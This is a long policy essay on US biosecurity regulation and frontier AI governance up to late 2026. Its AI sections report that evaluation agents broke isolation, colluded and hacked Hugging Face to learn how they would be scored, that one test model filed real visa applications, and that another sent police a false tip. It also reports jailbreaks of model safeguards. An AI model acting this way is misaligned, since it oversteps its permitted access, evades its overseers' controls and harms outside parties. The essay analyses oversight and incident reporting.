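The first person charged under the new possession offence was Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut. While clearing out a broken freezer, he had kept samples from a cow that died of anthrax decades earlier. Prosecutors dropped the charge in exchange for community service. Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials missing in January 2003, then told the FBI he had destroyed them by accident. That December, a jury convicted him on 47 counts.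 Three counts concerned a shipment of plague bacteria to Tanzania, and the rest were mostly about money from research contracts. He was sentenced to two years in prison. Other scientists concluded that reporting a problem could be dangerous, which is harmful because the system relies on laboratories to report their own accidents.

### An insider with permission

In 2008 the FBI was preparing a case over the 2001 anthrax letters against Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself that July. The Justice Department closed the investigation in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. The department had earlier suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and had paid about $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit.

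The scientific case against Ivins rested on a flask of spores that he kept. When technicians grew bacteria from the letters, a few colonies looked unusual, and scientists developed tests for four of the mutations that caused the difference. The FBI found all four mutations in only eight of the samples it had collected, and traced all eight samples to the flask.

A National Research Council committee reviewed this work at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, and whoever sent the letters had grown new spores rather than using those in the flask directly. The committee concluded that the science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. It did not judge the rest of the case, such as the hours Ivins had spent alone in his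 laboratory at night before the letters went out.

If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the attack, neither the 1996 rule nor the 2002 act would have stopped him. He worked in a secure government laboratory and was authorized to handle anthrax. He had a long history of psychiatric trouble, but the FBI's database check covers only commitments ordered by a court, and no court had committed him. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists, which a federal court had allowed to see his medical records, concluded in 2011 that his history should have kept him from working with anthrax and that the Army could have learned of it by asking. If the FBI was wrong about Ivins, the culprit was still probably someone with access to the Ames strain and the skill to prepare it.

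Officials revised the rules to guard against insiders. A 2010 executive order told them to identify the most dangerous agents, and from 2013 people who worked with these "Tier 1" agents had to pass their employer's suitability assessment. The employer then had to keep watching for warning signs. This addresses the risk of an insider like Ivins more directly than a database search does, but it depends on colleagues reporting one another and on supervisors who may be reluctant to lose a productive scientist.

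### What happened to research

Scientists had feared that the laws would drive people out of the field. According to *Pathogen Security*, the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman argued that the controls might hinder research on vaccines and treatments and so leave society more vulnerable to the diseases these pathogens cause.

Dias and colleagues (2010) looked for such effects in the published literature in a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the 2002 act, and the people and institutions that wrote them. They compared these with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. They also divided the number of American papers by the research money awarded.

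More people published on anthrax and Ebola after 2002, and institutions collaborated more. However, authors also left the field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The largest change was in the number of papers published per million dollars of funding, which fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. The paper described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research.

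Output also fell for *Klebsiella*, from 26 papers to 17, so something other than the select agent rules was making research more expensive. If the same trend affected all three pathogens, it would account for a decline by a factor of about 1.5 in each. The remaining decline would be a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and only 1.5 for Ebola.

Even these smaller figures may overstate what the laws did. Congress greatly increased spending on biodefence after the letters, and a field that receives a sudden increase in money tends to get less from each extra dollar. Some of the money paid for new laboratories or drug development, which produce few papers, and papers appear years after a grant. The study shows that research became less efficient when the rules and the money arrived together, but it cannot separate their effects. It also measured output in papers, although one good vaccine may be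 worth more than a hundred papers.

The benefits are even harder to measure. The lack of another attack like the anthrax letters is weak evidence that the rules worked, because there had been none before 2001 either. The reporting duties did at least produce information. CDC staff counted 727 laboratory reports of possible thefts, losses and releases from 2004 to 2010. These included 11 infections among laboratory workers and one shipment lost in transit, but no confirmed theft.

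### The accidents of 2014

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them and passed the material to two other CDC laboratories that were not equipped for live anthrax. Staff had checked samples for growth after only 24 hours. They then tried to sterilise the culture plates, but the steriliser door would not open, so they put the plates back in the incubator. On 13 June somebody noticed bacteria growing on one of them. CDC gave antibiotics to dozens of people who might have been exposed, and nobody fell ill.

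While reviewing its own safety, CDC disclosed that another of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a sample of a milder bird flu strain with the deadly H5N1 strain. The Department of Agriculture had discovered the contamination in May, after the sample killed the department's chickens, but CDC's director did not hear about it until July. On 1 July, a government scientist in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room. Under an international agreement, only one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia may keep the virus.

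The Army had a similar but larger problem. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that the Defense Department shipped live anthrax for years to laboratories in several states and abroad. The senders believed that radiation had killed it, and dead anthrax was exempt from the select agent rules. A private company that received some of the live anthrax discovered the mistake in May 2015. Officials then changed the rules to require laboratories to show that their methods of killing a pathogen worked.

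CDC and the Department of Agriculture each ran laboratories that held select agents while also enforcing the rules on everyone else. They had agreed to inspect each other's laboratories rather than their own, but GAO reported in 2017 that the programme was still not independent enough. It also found that the two agencies had not formally assessed which activities posed the highest risk, so they could not be sure that inspectors were focusing on those activities.

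Experts told GAO that checking inventories took a lot of time and did little to prevent theft. Lawmakers had borrowed the method from accounting for fissile material, which it suits because a thief would need to take kilograms, and an inventory would show the loss. But bacteria multiply, so a thief could take a trace from a vial, grow more and leave the count unchanged.

### Experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous

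The select agent rules mainly control who may hold a pathogen, and have much less to do with whether a particular experiment is wise. Whether such experiments were wise became a public issue in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced that they had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 might start a human pandemic. Critics feared that the research might cause a pandemic or show someone else how to cause one.

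The government responded with a series of policies on what became known as gain-of-function research. It introduced reviews in 2012, paused funding for some experiments in October 2014, after the CDC accidents, and replaced the pause in 2017 with review by a panel at the health department. Critics cited by Reason (2025) complain that the panel saw only a handful of projects and allowed almost all of them. This mostly shows how much depends on who decides which projects go to review. The panel may also have been too lenient, or funders may have already rejected the worst proposals.

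A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had already prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy, and by 9 May no other agency had told institutions what to do instead. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) examines how the people responsible for laboratory safety viewed a policy that the government had "introduced, and then quickly rescinded".

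The May order gave officials 120 days, but the replacement policy appeared only on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research anywhere in the world. Research is dangerous under the policy if it could have serious consequences for society and it is meant to achieve, does achieve, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

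If research "could potentially" produce such an outcome, the government may still fund it once a single national review body confirms that the ban does not cover it. The body should normally answer within 90 days. Funding for this research will depend largely on where the body's members draw the line between a substantial risk and a mere possibility. Virologists often cannot tell in advance which side of that line an experiment falls on, because they run the experiment to find out what will happen.

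Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If a funded project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy's main omission is privately funded laboratories, which the 1976 guidelines also left out. An institution that takes federal money for the life sciences must report its risky private projects every year, but the government only "strongly encourages" other institutions to follow the policy, and it acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would need a new law.

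Infectious disease specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that the restrictions could weaken preparation for future outbreaks. The policy exempts the development of essential vaccines and treatments and allows faster review in emergencies. But early research on how a virus evolves may help vaccine makers long before it counts as vaccine development.

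Meanwhile, the work that agencies had flagged stayed on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers in July that the pause would last until the agency had issued its own requirements. The review body was due by 18 October. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to publish their guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027.

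### Ordering DNA by post

A register of stored pathogens cannot account for one that somebody builds from scratch. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had reconstructed horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought from a commercial supplier. The project cost about $100,000. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that the select agent rules cover synthetic DNA that can produce a complete listed virus, but not dangerous sequences shorter than a whole genome.

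Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders by comparing each one with the sequences of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. The government first recommended this in 2010, as a voluntary practice (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a firmer version, partly because of fears that AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders.

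Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His own order in May gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the screening rules, which his administration called inadequate. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House that it was still unclear whether a new version existed.

The new DNA screening policy came out on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its requirements. Federally funded researchers must use certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Desktop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory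 must not run any job that an approved screening program has not authorised.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening programs, including by trying to fool them. Previously, suppliers largely vouched for their own screening. Independent testing is useful because, as researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025, AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade existing screening software. The companies had issued fixes by the time the paper appeared.

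Some of the specialists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Science*, welcomed the policy but saw gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed to orders too short to be screened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that machines already in laboratories are exempt, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called mandatory, verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

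The next president could also withdraw the policy, as Trump did with the last one. Private buyers can use suppliers that do not screen, and those suppliers can undercut the ones that do. NTI reports that major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, and that bipartisan bills are before both houses of Congress (S. 3741 and H.R. 10197). In 2002, eight months after the anthrax letters, Congress passed a law that applied to everyone. There has been no comparable attack since to push Congress to extend that law to DNA orders.

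## Frontier AI by executive action, 2023 to 2026: reporting, testing and a voluntary accord

President Biden's 2023 order mostly concerned AI and dealt only briefly with synthetic DNA. It included the first American rule requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government what they were building.

The Biden administration began with voluntary commitments from companies. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to share information about risks. Eight more companies joined that September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. The average score was only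 a little over half, and the average for protecting weights was 17 per cent. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored badly, so the low scores mainly show how little outsiders could check.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined $10,000 or imprisoned for a year.

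The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic. Training a large language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (weight) for each fragment of text it processes. A model with a trillion parameters trained on ten trillion fragments would have needed 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ operations, or 6 × 10²⁵, and its developer would not have had to report it. If the developer had doubled the amount of text, the total would have been 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the duty would have applied. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

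Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each. The threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days at full theoretical speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent.

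A company could apply this threshold before it started training, which is an advantage over any test of a finished model. But the threshold measured the computing used in training rather than how dangerous the model was. Developers can improve a model considerably after the main training run, or train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Such thresholds also become outdated, as the computer export limits had.

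The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun compelling developers to report. Officials did not publish the reports, and the Defense Production Act restricts the release of confidential business information, so outsiders cannot judge what the government learned from them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would require companies above the thresholds to notify the bureau every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

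The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending a reporting duty that had lasted less than fifteen months. Three days later, Trump ordered his advisers to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack. In May the Commerce Department dropped a Biden rule that would have put the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations under export control.

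### Institutes that test models

The United States and Britain both announced institutes for testing frontier models in November 2023. Britain's grew out of a task force with £100 million to spend, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. The American institute began inside NIST, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024. Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with instructions to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

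Neither institute can require access to a model or block its release, so each depends on agreements with developers. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading companies had not yet given the British institute access to models before release. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies.

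Access has produced useful findings. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. By combining them with another attack, its testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI also reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The British institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, although this took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

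OpenAI had good reason to fix a flaw that could embarrass it and endanger its customers. These examples are weaker evidence of what a company would do if an institute found a danger that the company could remove only by delaying a valuable product.

### The order of June 2026

By the spring of 2026, the best models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and the Trump administration returned to the question of testing. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Pompilio (2026) writes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the order was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May.

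*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, which the director of the NSA would use to decide which were "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it even to trusted partners. Developers and officials would choose those partners together, so that banks, hospitals and utilities could repair their systems before attackers had the same tools.

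Biden's order set its threshold by the amount of computation used to train a model, whereas Trump's uses what the model can do, which is closer to what officials fear. But outsiders cannot know where the new threshold is or whether it is sensible. Trump's order also covers only cyber abilities, leaving out biological weapons and loss of control over a model. As with encryption, the NSA has two interests, because a model that finds flaws in software can help protect American networks or break into foreign ones.

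The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as part of a campaign against "overreaching and harmful" Biden-era policies. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them, but ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

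### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered to a small group of organisations defending important systems, but added safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards before the launch.

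On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every foreign national, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order did not cover Americans, but cutting them off too was the only practical way to comply at once. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known time the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

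The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds that five other companies testing Fable had also found a way to reach its full cyber abilities.

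Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor flaws that were already known. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), the company said the method amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do without a jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

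Both accounts could be partly right. A jailbreak may reveal only minor flaws in one demonstration and more serious ones elsewhere. Anthropic later added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026). The weakness was therefore real and fixable within weeks, but that does not settle whether it justified withdrawing the models.

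Just Security noted that the government published neither its order nor its reasons, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on 16 June. Members of Congress asked Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter. S&P Global quotes him as saying that it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When he was asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job. His answer leaves unclear whether CAISI had examined this jailbreak before the letter went out.

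On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies but kept Fable 5 blocked, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

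Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment". The week before, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after a government request. Compliance was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused such a request.

### Was using the model an export?

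The Commerce Department can use such a letter to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

Fable's users never received the technology, however. They sent requests over the internet and got answers back, while the weights stayed on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and had said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not the same as releasing it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although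 the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

The government's best answer is that a rival could distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds that, under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form is not an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that dangerous answers could count as controlled technology, but the letter named the models, not a particular kind of answer.

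Congress could have clarified the law. The House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court little to decide. The government had also changed course before a final ruling in the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases.

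### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The June order concentrated on the weeks before a release, but an alarming incident that summer began in a company's own tests. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during an evaluation of their hacking skills, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

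METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation would be scored rather than steal the answers.

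The investigation produced an unusually detailed public account of a failure, and OpenAI allowed it without a subpoena. But the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own systems. A government review of finished models could easily have missed the problem, because it lay in how the company isolated and monitored its agents during testing. Biden's order had at least asked developers about ongoing training, although it did not specifically require them to report accidents.

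OpenAI also decided for itself how to respond, pausing part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No federal body was responsible for judging whether that was long enough.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order he signed the same day directing the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of control in the one-page Accord. On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists.

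| Layer | What the companies promised | Dates agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and in use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems unexpectedly | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
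| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls and monitoring work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive reports from the team and the auditor | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Managers in a hurry can overrule a company's safety team without the directors hearing about it. This design addresses that weakness because the auditor reports to independent directors and can bypass those managers. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle their internal minimum standards. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules even if those rules are weak. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but under accounting standards and a regulator that the companies do not control.

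No law enforces the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". A company that misses a date faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Existing law might sometimes help indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and Anthropic, which filed in October to sell shares, must be careful about what it tells investors. But these laws only punish false statements and do not require a company to have good controls.

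The informality also creates a legal risk for the companies. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring note may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over alleged coordination to slow development. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon is among the six signatories, although Amazon reportedly found the weakness that led to the Fable order.

### The Super Intelligence Force

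On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times lists three vice chairs: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic in June, takes part from outside government, as does former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

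The task force must report on the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Under its reported charter, it must also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The findings go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. In the 1940s Congress gave its Joint Committee a legal right to be kept informed about atomic energy, but Congress has no such right here.

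The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this started the 120 days it has to make recommendations, which are therefore due by 12 February 2027. The task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biological risks, and the control of models. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of work on the Accord, and Michael took charge of designing a system for companies to report incidents. By the White House's account, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

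Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a body of this kind for stockbrokers. But brokers must by law join that body, and the commission can overrule it. An AI version without similar backing would be another voluntary commitment.

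### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reporting became urgent in the task force's first week, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and used that. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

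The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that defeat its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The definition excludes cases mainly caused by an attacker manipulating the agent, because those need a different remedy.

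The agencies also want reports of near-misses. These could be the most useful part of the scheme, since they show which safeguards fail repeatedly before a failure causes serious harm. Companies should keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, reconstruct what the agent did, find the cause and strengthen their controls before restarting.

A frank report can also serve as evidence against the company that wrote it, because it records what engineers knew and when. Hoefer points out this problem, and the government's own arrangements make it worse. The FTC, whose chairman helps lead the task force, is one of the agencies investigating alleged harms from AI. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which coordinates criminal and civil cases. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as the department's main point of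 contact with Clayton's group. A company lawyer might reasonably advise engineers to write as little as possible. After the prosecution of Thomas Butler, some scientists similarly concluded that reporting missing plague samples could be dangerous. Protection from lawsuits for prompt and honest reports would help, but it should not cover the underlying negligence, or a company could escape liability by reporting it.

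Clayton said on 17 October that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). A duty to report would not help with incidents that a company has failed to notice. In July, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew about the incident.

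### Speed, candour and the race with China

The administration has a good argument from speed. AI models change within months, and the government published its practices on control incidents within days of the visa disclosure. Congress would have taken far longer to pass a law, and might have written definitions that were soon obsolete. Officials and companies have also cooperated quickly on a new danger to encryption. *AI #197*, by thezvi, describes statements in which federal agencies and companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI urged a rapid move to encryption that future quantum computers could not break. On 3 December the task force and the Accord's signatories repeated the government's view that recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

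Speed also made the Fable order possible, but the reasoning behind it was poor, or at least nobody outside could examine it. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but with third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic was then fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. This does not prove that officials acted out of hostility, but it does explain why a published standard would have helped the government too, if its technical case was as strong as it claimed.

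Clayton defends the informal approach as a way to keep discussion with companies "candid and comprehensive" without holding them back. Anthropic did report the visa applications itself, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate its agents. Both companies were candid by choice, however, and nobody knows how many incidents others kept to themselves. Companies may also become less candid if they fear that officials can use what they learn to switch off a product overnight.

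The argument about China is the weakest of the three reasons for avoiding rules. Officials used the same rivalry to justify both leaving developers alone and ordering one of them to cut off access to its best models. The order took Fable 5 away from Americans for more than two weeks, along with a model that defenders were using to protect important systems. It also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from both models. A slower process with a clear standard might have done less harm to the United States' position in the race.

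Critics in Congress object most that little of this would outlast the administration. Representative Lori Trahan said that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. The reporting duty Biden imposed supports her case, since it had legal force and a new president still ended it in a day. The Accord would be even easier to abandon because it imposed no legal duty.

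## Frontier AI by statute, 2025 to 2026: disclosure, audits and the bills before Congress

While the White House relied on orders and promises, several states passed laws, which a new president cannot revoke in a day.

### The state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first of these statutes, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

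A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. It has 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. Large developers regularly send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

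California cannot block a model's release under this law. The law also sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company can comply by writing a weak framework and following it. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The law covers the same large developers as SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also created an office in its financial regulator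 to oversee the developers, with staff to read their filings.

Illinois followed with SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Lori Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes.

In 2026 California legislators considered who should check AI companies' claims. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. AB 1405 concerns the registration and conduct of AI auditors. Other states are considering this too. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators are discussing mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association,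 told the panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure.

The European Union imposed similar duties under less security pressure. Its AI Act grew out of product safety law and exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. Since August 2025, most developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

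The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The EU may find it easier to be strict because it has few frontier developers of its own to protect.

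### Which federal bill is which

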